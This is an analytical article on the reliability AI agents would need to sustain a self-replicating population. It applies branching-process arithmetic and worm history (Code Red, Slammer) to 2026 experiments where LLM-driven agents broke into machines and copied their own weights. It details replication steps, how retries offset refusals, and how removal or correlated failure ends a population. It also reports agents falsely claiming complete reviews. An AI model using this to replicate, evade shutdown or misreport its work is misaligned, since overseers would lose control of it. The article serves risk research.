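# How reliable AI agents would have to be to sustain their own population

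## What a self-sustaining population of AI agents is and how failed attempts enter the count

A self-sustaining population of AI agents is a set of running AI systems that replaces its own losses and obtains its own computing power without human help. AI risk researchers have written about the possibility since at least 2023, mainly because such a population would be much harder to contain than a single program on a known machine. The evidence so far covers parts of the process. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two 2025 studies of replication by AI agents. Neither showed replication that continued without human intervention through realistic obstacles, such as having to acquire resources and add computing power.

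How close AI agents are to sustaining their own population depends on how many failed attempts the population can survive. Some argue that copying themselves and earning money take so many steps that only a nearly perfect agent would complete them all. Others argue that most attempts can fail as long as enough succeed to make up for the population's losses.

### Agents, copies and the two conditions

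An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The surrounding software is called the scaffold, or by some researchers the harness. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical scaffold. It sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions, and the model responds with an action. The scaffold executes that action, for instance by running a command on a virtual machine, adds the result to the model's input, and starts the next round. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the scaffold may also track the state of the work and schedule checks and recovery. Because the same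 weights can do better or worse in different scaffolds, a success rate applies to a model and a scaffold together.

Kinniment and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, call the abilities behind a self-sustaining population "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has them to the extent that it can, on its own, make money, use money or other resources to obtain more computing power, install its weights and scaffold on new systems and improve itself, and recognise a failing strategy and adopt another. The definition does not require the system to take its weights from its developer, since someone may already have leaked or stolen them. In 2023 the team's four agents completed only the easiest of twelve test tasks, and the team considered even the tasks they failed considerably easier than replicating in the wild.

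Autonomous replication and adaptation describes what one system can do. Whether a population of such systems lasts depends on how fast it gains and loses members, and measuring that requires deciding what counts as a copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete replica as weights, application code and runtime environment, all working on another machine. An agent that uses a model through a provider does not need its own weights, as long as the new instance can also access the model. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) also require that a new member be able to help add more members. They count active systems, so moving weights to another server or restarting a program adds nothing by itself, and a controller with several subagents counts as one. The "recursive replication" test described in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* applies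 a similar standard by checking whether an agent's copy can carry out the same copying task.

To sustain itself, a population must replace the copies that drop out and cover its costs. Copies drop out when they exhaust their budget, lose access to a resource, or are detected and shut down. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls an agent economically self-funded when its expected revenue covers inference (running the model), storage and the fees of the online services it uses. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that an agent might run on free hosting for a while but would probably have to raise money over time; many experiments in self-funding fail and some succeed. The break-even rate is the success rate at which income equals the cost of all attempts, including failed ones. It can be well above or below the success rate needed for replacement.

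"Without human help" here means only that nobody has to keep the agents themselves going. A self-sustaining population may still depend on power stations, chip factories and paying customers. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra described in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence a far more demanding milestone, a "completely self-sufficient AI population" that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need robots to maintain the power supply and an industry to make new chips.

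### The reproduction number and the chance of extinction

An attempt is one complete try at a goal that matters to the population, such as setting up a working copy or finishing a paid job. The per-attempt success rate, p, is the share of attempts that reach the goal. Refusals and abandoned tries count as failures unless noted otherwise. This choice affects the numbers. Kinniment and colleagues, for example, overrode their models' refusals because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness.

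If a copy gets a attempts at making further copies before it stops running, and each success yields one working copy, then the average number of new copies it leaves is

R = a × p.

The reproduction number, R, is the number of attempts each copy makes, a, multiplied by the success rate. A population can last only if R is above 1. The success rate at which R reaches 1 is the replacement threshold, 1/a, which is 50% with two attempts per copy, 10% with ten, and 1% with a hundred. A failed attempt affects R only by using up one of the a attempts.

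Crawley and Tanaka calculate the same threshold differently. They divide the share of agents lost during the time one attempt takes by the number of agents a success adds, which gives the critical success rate. If a copy has a 10% risk of loss per attempt and each success adds one copy, the critical rate is 10%. This matches 1/a, because such a copy gets ten attempts on average. If each success made room for five new copies, the critical rate would fall to 2%.

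An average above 1 does not guarantee survival, since a small population can die out through bad luck. The standard way to calculate this risk is with a branching process, a model in which each individual leaves a random number of offspring. Francis Galton and Henry William Watson used it in the 1870s to study the disappearance of surnames. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* (Alexander and Day, 2010) applies it to new diseases in a form that also fits AI agents directly. An infected person has a number of contacts and infects each of them independently with a fixed probability, and R is the average number of contacts multiplied by that probability. Extinction is certain if R is 1 or less. If R is higher, extinction is less than certain, and its probability can be calculated.

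Take a founder with ten attempts at p = 0.15, so that R = 1.5, and let q be the probability that its line eventually dies out. For that to happen, every one of the ten attempts must either fail (probability 0.85) or produce a copy whose own line later dies out (probability 0.15 × q). Hence

q = (0.85 + 0.15q)^10,

and the solution is q ≈ 0.37. More than half of this risk falls on the founder itself, which has a 20% chance of making no copy at all. Ten founders with independent fortunes all fail to leave a lasting line with probability 0.37^10, or about 0.00005.

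These figures depend on every copy getting exactly ten attempts. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the extinction probability for n initial cases as 1/R^n. At R = 1.5, this is 0.67 for one founder and 0.017 for ten. The formula fits a population in which the number of descendants varies more widely. This can happen, for example, if each copy runs the same risk of shutdown after every attempt, so that many stop early and a few last very long. Both calculations use the same average, but the risk of extinction for ten founders differs by a factor of more than 300.

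A population below the threshold can also produce copies for some time. The same source gives the average outbreak size as 1/(1 − R), so a founder with R = 0.9 starts a line that averages ten agents, including the founder, before it ends. A few generations of successful copying are therefore weak evidence that R exceeds 1.

### How steps multiply within an attempt

The argument that agents must be nearly perfect starts with how errors compound over the steps of a single attempt. If an attempt takes twenty steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how agents with even a small error rate per step go from working reliably on short tasks to "near-systematic failure" on long ones.

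How often each step may fail depends on the success rate p required of the whole attempt. With twenty steps, each may fail 11% of the time if p = 0.10 is enough, but only 0.05% of the time, about two hundred times less often, if p = 0.99 is required. The table extends the calculation to attempts of a hundred steps.

| Success rate the attempt must reach | Attempts per copy at which this is the replacement threshold | Tolerable failure per step, 20 steps | Tolerable failure per step, 100 steps |
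|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 21% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 11% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 2 | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| 99% | about 1 | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Step accuracy also limits how long an attempt can be. Wang and colleagues calculate that if an agent gets 99% of its steps right, its chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps. The chance stays above one in ten up to 229 steps, but requiring 99% success overall would limit the agent to a single step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that these lengths grow quickly once step accuracy is already high. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases the length at which the agent has about an even chance of success from 69 steps to 693. The same sensitivity affects an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.

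Real agents do not follow the formula closely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and told them at each turn which number to add to a running total, so the task tested neither planning nor knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Without intermediate reasoning, even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

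Recovery works in the opposite direction. In a model by Wang and colleagues, an agent makes an error at 3% of steps, and each further step with the error uncorrected has a 5% chance of permanently ruining the run. About 10% of runs survive a hundred steps if the agent can't recover, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance per step of correcting the error. The parameters are illustrative, but they show that a low rate of correction can ruin most runs even when errors are rare. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and reports that long runs tend to end either well or in complete derailment. In population calculations, measuring p on complete attempts is therefore safer than calculating it by multiplying the success rates of single steps.

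### At least one success, or every one

Evaluators run an agent several times on the same task and summarise the results in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and all-k success is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k (*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, 2026) and all-k success is p^k. With p = 0.5 and three attempts, pass@3 is 87.5% and all-3 success is 12.5%. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced all-k success, under the name pass^k, for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same kind of case right every time.

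The founder with ten attempts at p = 0.15 has a pass@10 of 80%. Its chance of succeeding all ten times is about six in a billion, but that number is irrelevant to copying. Pass@k is not a substitute for R either, because it does not count successes after the first. At the replacement threshold, with ten attempts at 10%, pass@10 is already 65%.

All-k success is the relevant measure where a single failure ends a copy. A copy that must pay a hosting bill every month, and succeeds 95% of the time, has a 54% chance of lasting a year. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough for an assistant that works beside a person, but not for a system that runs on its own. That standard is meant for people who deploy agents and bear the consequences of their mistakes. It applies to a self-sustaining population only for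 tasks that the population cannot retry.

The gap between the two measures is wide in current systems. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models twenty times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks but every time on only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the best all-20 result, succeeding every time on 47.53%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats a low all-k result beside a high pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance exploration, in which case retries help.

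Repeated attempts help much less when the same tasks keep failing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of its attempts on the business tasks. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have passed about 0.002% of them in all twenty of twenty attempts, but it did so on 46.89%. Its successes were concentrated on tasks it could do almost every time, so its success rate on the others was lower. If a population meets an obstacle its agents cannot pass, an average success rate that mostly reflects easier work does not help it.

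### Four assumptions behind the arithmetic

The low thresholds above hold only if attempts are cheap. A copy with $100 to spend gets ten attempts at $10 each. If the price doubles, the replacement threshold also doubles, from 10% to 20%. Some failures also cost more than the attempt itself. An agent that receives no confirmation may repeat an action that went through, and if that action was a payment, it pays twice. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials.

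The figure of 0.00005 for ten founders also assumes that they fail independently. Copies usually share a model, a supplier and a set of weaknesses, so many can fail together, which is called correlated failure. If there were a one-in-twenty chance of an event that stopped all ten at once, such as exposure of the whole population, the risk of extinction would be above 0.05, a thousand times higher.

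Dependence can also help a population. Crawley and Tanaka model agents that pool their discoveries, so their success rate rises with their number. In their example, a population of sixteen agents shrinks because they succeed 10% of the time and need to succeed 20% of the time. Above roughly 463 agents, the population would grow without any single agent improving. They chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured how the success rate of replication changes with group size.

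An agent that retries must also be able to tell success from failure. Software tests can often show whether code works, but agents judge their own work poorly. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that in 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. They also cite an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, and in most of those runs claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. When an agent copies itself, failing to recognise a success does less harm, because a working copy acts whether or not its parent has recognised it. But a parent that wrongly believes it has succeeded may stop trying.

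Finally, R = a × p assumes that every copy is equal to its parent. Copying the weights exactly preserves the model, but a new copy may start with less money or poorer access and so get fewer attempts. Copying with changes is riskier. In the experiments in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), small models altered themselves as they reproduced, and most mutations were lethal. A language model can also set its mutation rate to zero, and its descendants are then exact copies and no longer evolve.

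## Computer worms: Code Red in 2001 and an AI-driven worm in 2026

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network without human help. Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003 spread across the internet although fewer than one in ten thousand of their attempts to copy themselves succeeded. In June 2026, researchers reported on a worm driven by a language model. It succeeded on about one attempt in three but needed days to spread through a small test network.

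### How Code Red grew on one success in 12,000

Code Red infected computers that ran an unpatched version of Microsoft's web server software. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. Each copy picked internet addresses at random and tried to infect whatever machine it found there. About 4.3 billion addresses were possible. If the 359,000 machines were all the vulnerable ones, the chance that a random probe would hit one of them was

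p = 359,000 / 4,295,000,000 ≈ 1/12,000.

A copy therefore needed about 12,000 probes to replace itself. Moore and colleagues observed roughly 11 probes per second from each infected machine, so 12,000 probes would take about 18 minutes.

The figures above imply that each infected machine infected 3.3 others per hour, but *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) estimated from the worm's measured growth that the rate early in the outbreak was about 1.8. Some vulnerable machines were probably switched off for part of the day, and the average copy may have probed more slowly. At 1.8 per hour, a copy took 33 minutes to replace itself. Most copies kept running until midnight UTC, when the worm's code made them stop spreading. A copy from the start of the outbreak could have made about 25 others by then if uninfected machines had remained plentiful.

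Code Red could spread despite so many failures because each failed probe took only a fraction of a second, and the owners of the infected machines paid for the electricity and bandwidth. Failures also rarely led to the loss of a copy, since only a few owners patched, restarted or disconnected their machines that day. Because the copies were exact, each could make as many attempts as its parent, with the same chance of success.

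If each machine had been able to send only 10,000 probes in total, R would have been about 0.84, and each founder's line would have died out after an average of six copies, including the founder.

An earlier version of the worm spread slowly because its copies did not fail independently. It appeared a week before the large outbreak and exploited the same flaw, but its random-number generator always started from the same values, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order and found machines that were already infected or immune. Staniford and colleagues describe its growth as linear, meaning that the number of infected machines rose by a steady amount instead of doubling. The 19 July version corrected this error and was otherwise almost identical.

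### Logistic growth and how the outbreaks ended

A worm that picks its targets at random slows down as it succeeds, because more and more of its probes hit machines that already carry it. Let K be the number of machines that one copy infects per hour at the start, and x the share of vulnerable machines infected so far. Each copy then infects K(1 − x) machines per hour, and the infected share grows at the rate

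dx/dt = K x (1 − x).

The solution is the logistic curve,

x = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))),

where T is the time at which half the vulnerable machines are infected. Growth is exponential at first and levels off as x approaches 1. With K = 1.8, the number of copies initially doubles every 23 minutes, and the infected share rises from 1% to 99% in just over five hours.

The curve describes Code Red fairly well. It predicts that new infections peak at KN/4 per hour, when half of the N vulnerable machines are infected. Moore and colleagues fitted the curve with N = 360,000 and K = 1.6, which gives a peak of 2,400 new infections per minute. They measured a peak of just over 2,000 per minute, although a gap in their data began at about that time.

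By midnight the worm was close to saturation. According to Staniford and colleagues, the number of copies had stopped rising a few hours before the built-in stop. Zou, Gong and Towsley, in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, add that countermeasures by internet providers and users, and congestion caused by the worm, also slowed its growth.

A few copies survived on machines whose clocks were wrong, and on 1 August they started a second outbreak. Staniford and colleagues estimated K at about 0.7 for this outbreak and inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues tested samples of the machines infected in July and found a smaller improvement. Only 32% had the patch before the second outbreak, rising to 64% after it. On either estimate, each probe was considerably less likely to succeed than in July. The worm still reached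 about 275,000 machines by midnight, because even at K = 0.7 a copy needed only 86 minutes to replace itself.

Slammer, which appeared in January 2003, had a lower success rate but spread much faster. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports at least 75,000 infected machines, so a random probe had about a 1 in 57,000 chance of success. Each copy sent around 4,000 probes per second in the early phase, enough for one success every 14 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same team, reports that the number of copies doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

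Slammer's growth stopped following the logistic curve after about three minutes. By then its copies were sending a total of 55 million probes per second, and parts of the network were saturated, so additional copies had to compete with existing ones for bandwidth. If 75,000 copies had shared that total equally, each would have sent about 730 probes per second, less than a fifth of a copy's early rate. Many network operators began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but it had infected almost every machine it could long before then.

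### The AI-driven worm of 2026

Code Red and Slammer each exploited a single flaw, and patching that flaw stopped the worm. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm whose copies are AI agents. A language model examines each machine and works out how to attack it. The model is an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single GPU.

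The team ran the worm 15 times for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. Each run began with one copy and continued without human help. In an average run, the worm identified the weaknesses of 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. The longest line of descent in each run averaged 5.1 generations, and the longest in any run had seven.

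The paper states that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but it took over 23.1 of 33 machines, which is 70%. The 73.8% matches the share taken over among machines with a correctly identified weakness, 23.1 of 31.3. The paper's other headline figure, that 61.8% of the network had a working copy of the worm, is correct.

These totals combine the results of many attempts on the same machines. A single attempt had to pass three stages. The worm correctly identified the weakness in 82% of attempts, took over the machine in 44%, and installed a working copy in 88% of the cases where it had control. Guan and colleagues describe the 44% as a share of all attempts, but their results for individual machines add up to 337 takeovers in 996 attempts, or 34%. The numbers fit together much better if the 44% refers to attempts that had passed the first stage. The success rate of a complete attempt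 is then

p = 0.82 × 0.44 × 0.88 ≈ 0.32.

Dividing the number of new copies by the number of attempts gives almost the same result. The 15 runs produced about 306 copies from 996 attempts, a success rate of 31%.

For these counts, the team inspected every machine from outside to check whether the worm controlled it and whether a copy was running there. They did not rely on the worm's own records because the agent had occasionally rewritten its own code. The 82% is less certain than the other figures because another language model judged whether the worm had identified the right weakness.

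### How retries made up for a small model's errors

The model's most common problem was careless execution. In 66% of the failures at the takeover stage, it identified the weakness and chose a suitable approach but wrote faulty code or used a tool incorrectly. In another 25%, it identified the type of weakness but could not locate it on the machine. Small models also tend to lose track of earlier findings and repeat failed approaches.

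The scaffold reduced some of these errors before any retry. It stored findings and failures outside the model's limited input, checked new plans against earlier failures, and limited how many steps a copy could take on one part of an attempt. For the last stage, the researchers supplied ready-made tools because the model had kept making syntax errors when it tried to install copies by itself. The 88% success rate at that stage therefore measures the model and these tools together.

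When an attempt still failed, the copy moved on, and it or another copy could try the same machine again later. Copies shared what they found and reserved targets so that no two would work on the same machine. Each retry started a new line of reasoning, so it could avoid repeating the previous mistake. On one machine, only 9 of 44 attempts (20%) succeeded, but the worm averaged about three attempts per run and took over the machine in 9 of 15 runs (60%).

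Retries were much less useful on the hardest machines. The easiest machine fell at the first attempt in every run, while the hardest fell once in 54 attempts. The six hardest machines took up 310 of the 996 attempts but accounted for only 19 of the 337 takeovers. On the other 27 machines, 46% of attempts succeeded. Because the easy machines fell first, the hard ones made up a growing share of the remaining targets, and the worm slowed down well before it had filled the network.

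### Why R has to be read from early growth

An average run ended with 21.4 copies, the founder and its 20.4 descendants, so each copy had made 0.95 new ones on average (20.4 / 21.4). The formula R = a × p gives the same number, because each copy made about 3.1 attempts and 31% succeeded. Read as a reproduction number, 0.95 would mean the population was dying out.

In every outbreak that stops, the average number of new copies made per copy is below 1. Each copy except the founder has exactly one parent, so N copies have made N − 1 new ones, an average of 1 − 1/N. For Code Red, with one founder, the average would be 0.999997. This average shows how large an outbreak became, but not how fast it grew or whether it could have continued.

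Epidemiologists use the size of finished outbreaks to estimate R for diseases that cannot sustain themselves. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, applied this method to chains of monkeypox infection in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the 1980s and estimated R at 0.30. The method works there because each chain ended when the last patients happened to infect nobody. Code Red instead stopped because it had run out of machines and reached its built-in deadline. The AI-driven worm stopped because the researchers ended the run, when many of its last copies had had little time to make others.

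For a population that may be able to sustain itself, R has to be estimated from the early phase, while targets are still plentiful. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* explains that researchers often estimate R from the rate of exponential growth and the generation interval, the time between an infection and the infections it causes. For a worm whose copies all spread at the same rate, R is simply K multiplied by the average lifetime of a copy, so it exceeds 1 if the average copy lasts longer than 1/K, the time a copy needs to replace itself.

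Guan and colleagues do not give a value for K, but their results allow a rough estimate. The worm's growth was linear at first, and it reached half the network in about five days, an average of 3.3 machines per day. If it grew at exactly this rate from the start, there were 2.65 copies on average during the first day, and a copy took about 19 hours to replace itself. Over the first five days, a copy took an average of 2.8 days to replace itself.

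| Worm | Success per attempt | Attempts early in the outbreak | Time a copy needed to replace itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | 1 in 12,000 | 11 per second by each copy | 33 minutes |
| Slammer, 2003 | 1 in 57,000 | 4,000 per second by each copy | 12 seconds |
| AI-driven worm, 2026 | about 1 in 3 | 9 or 10 per day by all copies together | 19 hours to 3 days |

The AI-driven worm had by far the highest success rate but was also by far the slowest. It needed hundreds of calls to the language model for each target, whereas a Slammer probe was one small packet of data.

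The AI-driven worm's population grew linearly, so each copy made fewer new copies as the population grew, and the estimate depends on the period chosen. A shortage of computing power probably explains the linear growth. All 15 runs shared 30 GPUs at the same time, so the model could handle only about ten requests at once for each run, however many copies were sending them. Additional copies then had to share a fixed number of attempts, much as Slammer's copies shared the available bandwidth. Guan and colleagues attribute the later slowdown to the shortage of easy targets, but they did not vary the computing power to test its effect.

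### Conditions that favoured the AI-driven worm

The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine on the test network, and every machine could reach every other. In ten runs, a setup error made one of the machines impossible to take over. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, p would have fallen from 31% to about 3%. A copy would then have needed between eight days and four weeks to replace itself, assuming that an attempt on a secure machine takes as long as any other. On a real network, some machines may also be unable to reach others, which would leave each copy with fewer targets.

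The AI-driven worm, however, would still have targets after one flaw was patched, unlike Code Red. Three of the machines had flaws that became public only after the model was trained. The worm could look up published information about these flaws, and it took control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%).

The network also had no security software running, nobody removed copies during the runs, and the worm made no effort to hide. Failed attempts therefore only delayed the worm, and copies could last until the end of the experiment. If defenders had removed each copy after an average of 12 hours, a replacement time of 19 hours would have given an R of about 0.6, and the population would have died out. Guan and colleagues note that the worm's slow pace gives defenders more time to respond than earlier worms did, but they expect this advantage to shrink as models become faster and cheaper to run.

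Defenders would have to shut down every copy of such a worm, because a single missed copy can start the spread again. In one run, which the team excluded from its results, the worm spread unusually fast because the researchers had accidentally included the network's management passwords in its files. After 80 hours they shut down every copy except one, which they overlooked. That copy spread through the network again, as Code Red had returned from a few machines with wrong clocks.

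The evidence that the worm could sustain itself is weakest on computing power. Guan and colleagues conclude that "self-sustaining AI-driven cyber-threats are no longer theoretical", but in the main experiment the researchers provided the GPUs. A new copy sent its requests for the model to its parent, which passed them back through earlier copies to the first machine, which forwarded them to shared GPUs outside the network. Losing that first machine would have cut off every copy from the model.

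The design is meant to avoid this problem by installing the model on any captured machine that has a suitable GPU. The team tested this step separately by giving the agent full control of such machines in advance and asking it to set up a copy with its own model. The agent succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). On the same machines, it installed a copy that relied on a model hosted elsewhere in 30 of 32 attempts (93.8%).

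Five of the 33 machines in the main experiment were meant to represent computers with GPUs. When they were set up correctly, the worm took over slightly more than four of them per run on average. It had a 68.8% chance of installing the model on each, so about three would have been able to run it, or somewhat more with retries. Those three would have had to do the reasoning for a population of about twenty, and losing them would have stopped all the copies at once, a case of correlated failure. In Anthropic's test of small models spreading across cheap devices, each device instead runs its own model, though slowly.

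Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of the coding errors that caused most failures. On this test network, 31% of attempts already succeeded, so a worm that never failed could spread only about three times as fast at the same pace of attempts. More computing power could speed it up further by allowing more attempts per day. On a well-defended network, where the present model would rarely succeed, a better model could make a much larger difference.

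## Palisade Research's test of models copying themselves to other machines

In the main test of the AI-driven worm, all copies used a model that the researchers hosted. In May 2026, the US group Palisade Research published a test in which each new copy had its own model. The agent had to break into another machine, move the weights there and get them running. The most successful agent did this in 81% of attempts. Even at that rate, a line of copies with one attempt each would end after about four hops on average. With four attempts per copy, a success rate of 33% would be enough for growth.

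### Earlier tests on machines the agents could already use

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues told two agents to make a running copy of themselves on the machine they were already using. An agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten. Neither agent refused. In three trials, the Llama agent did not work out how to copy itself. For example, it did not recognize that a copy needs a running model, or it started a dummy server instead of the model.

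In another failed trial, an agent shut down its own model server and so stopped running. A population loses more than one attempt to this kind of failure, because the copy also loses all the attempts it had left. Both agents also made a copy that made another copy, but Pan and colleagues give no success rate for these chains.

A larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), followed in March 2025 and tested 32 models ten times each. Eleven copied themselves at least once, and the best succeeded in 70% of trials. The new copy had to run in a separate container, an isolated environment on the same server, and the instructions included the login details the agent needed to obtain a container. Neither study required the agent to break into any system.

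### The task and its eight milestones

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports Palisade's test. Each run began with an agent on one machine and a second machine as its target. The target had GPUs powerful enough to run the model and a web application in which the researchers had planted a flaw. The researchers told the agent which machine to target but not what the flaw was.

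The team tracked eight milestones. To break in, the agent had to find the web application, obtain login details, log in and gain full control of the machine. To install a copy, it had to locate the weights on its own machine, copy them to the target, start a model server there and get an answer from the model. A run counted as a success once the copy answered, whether or not it could make another copy.

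The team told four open-weight Qwen models from Alibaba to copy themselves, and three succeeded at least once. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights are not publicly available (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). The Claude and GPT models instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, the largest of the four Qwen models.

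The team ran more than 1,000 experiments. The table shows how many of the runs against the first target reached each stage.

| Model | All runs | Did not refuse | Gained full control | Copied the weights | Started the model server | Working copy | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
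| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
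| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

### Where the runs failed

When the Claude and GPT models did not refuse, they gained full control of the target in 264 of 277 runs (95%), but only 49 runs (18%) ended with a working copy. For the AI-driven worm, breaking in was the harder part, partly because its researchers had supplied installation tools and a hosted model. In Palisade's test, the flaws were easy to exploit, but the agent had to move about 119 gigabytes of weights and set up the model by itself.

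The progress from Claude Opus 4 to 4.6 therefore came entirely from installation. Opus 4 always broke in, but 27 of its 34 failures came during the transfer of the weights. Opus 4.5 usually completed the transfer and started the server, but in 20 runs the copied model never gave an answer. Opus 4.6 failed at that last step only five times. A single weak step had kept the overall success rate low, and the rate rose steeply once the models could do that step.

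The first Qwen agent broke into the target and then had to launch a second agent to install the copy, so that neither would fill its context window. In half of the runs where Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target, it never launched the second agent. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after the launch to full context windows and timeouts during the transfer, "rather than capability limits", but this does not explain the failures before the launch, which were more common. A scaffold that launched the second agent automatically might prevent many of those earlier failures. If it had worked every time, and the second agents had succeeded as often as they did in the test, the success rate would have risen from 19% to 38%.

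Qwen3.6-27B had more trouble breaking in. It failed to obtain the login details in 20 of 48 runs and failed to start the model server in another 11. Its overall success rate of 33% equals GPT-5.4's, but GPT-5.4 worked as a single agent and installed a much larger model than the one Qwen3.6-27B had to copy.

### What counting refusals does to the success rate

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their headline success rates because they wanted to measure ability. Counting refusals as failures lowers Qwen3.5-122B's rate from 9 of 47 (19%) to 9 of 124 (7%), and GPT-5.4's from 12 of 36 (33%) to 12 of 82 (15%). For Qwen3.5-122B, the number of attempts each copy needs to replace itself rises from about 5 to about 14. Opus 4.6 seldom refused, so its rate falls only from 81% to 73%.

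Whether refusals should count as failures depends on who starts the population. Someone who launches it on purpose can retrain an open-weight model not to refuse, so the relevant success rate is the one that excludes refusals. People who can reach a model only through its developer's service cannot do this, so for them refusals still count as failures.

A refusal probably also takes less time than other failures. Successful copying took 30 to 60 minutes, while an agent that refuses at the outset stops almost at once. If time limits a copy's attempts, it can refuse many times and still have time to try again.

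Retrying after a refusal helps only if the model might comply on the next attempt. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, in none against the second and in 78% against the third and a substitute for it. The team suspected that the third target's name, which appeared in the instructions, had caused many of the refusals there. If each attempt had an independent 62% chance of refusal, a copy would have a 15% chance of refusing four times in a row. If the wording of the instructions determined whether the model refused, and every attempt used the same wording, that chance would be 62%. Copies that inherit their parent's instructions could then all refuse together.

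### Later generations of copies

To test whether a copy could make further copies, the researchers saved the state of machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself and started new runs from them against a second target. They then did the same with the copies those runs produced. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19% on the first hop from one machine to another, 9% on the second (10 of 114) and 6% on the third (6 of 94). Counting refusals, the third hop succeeded in 6 of 421 runs, or 1.4%. At that rate, a copy would need about 70 attempts to replace itself.

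Air and colleagues conclude that the copies mostly kept their parents' abilities. Their results support this for breaking in, where the copies gained full control in 94% of runs on the second hop and 96% on the third, compared with 64% on the first. But the share of break-ins that led to a working copy fell from 30% to 9% and then 7%. The weights were the same, so the model had not become worse. However, the first agent worked in an environment that the researchers had prepared, while later ones worked with whatever setup their parent had left. If this caused the decline, the success rate on the first hop overstates what later generations could do. The targets also changed from hop to hop, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

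In some runs, the agent that installed the copy also had to launch it against the next target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16, both about 6%. The team calls these rates close to the usual ones, but the table lists 19% for Qwen3.5-122B and 13% for Qwen3.6-35B. With only three successes in all, the difference could be due to chance.

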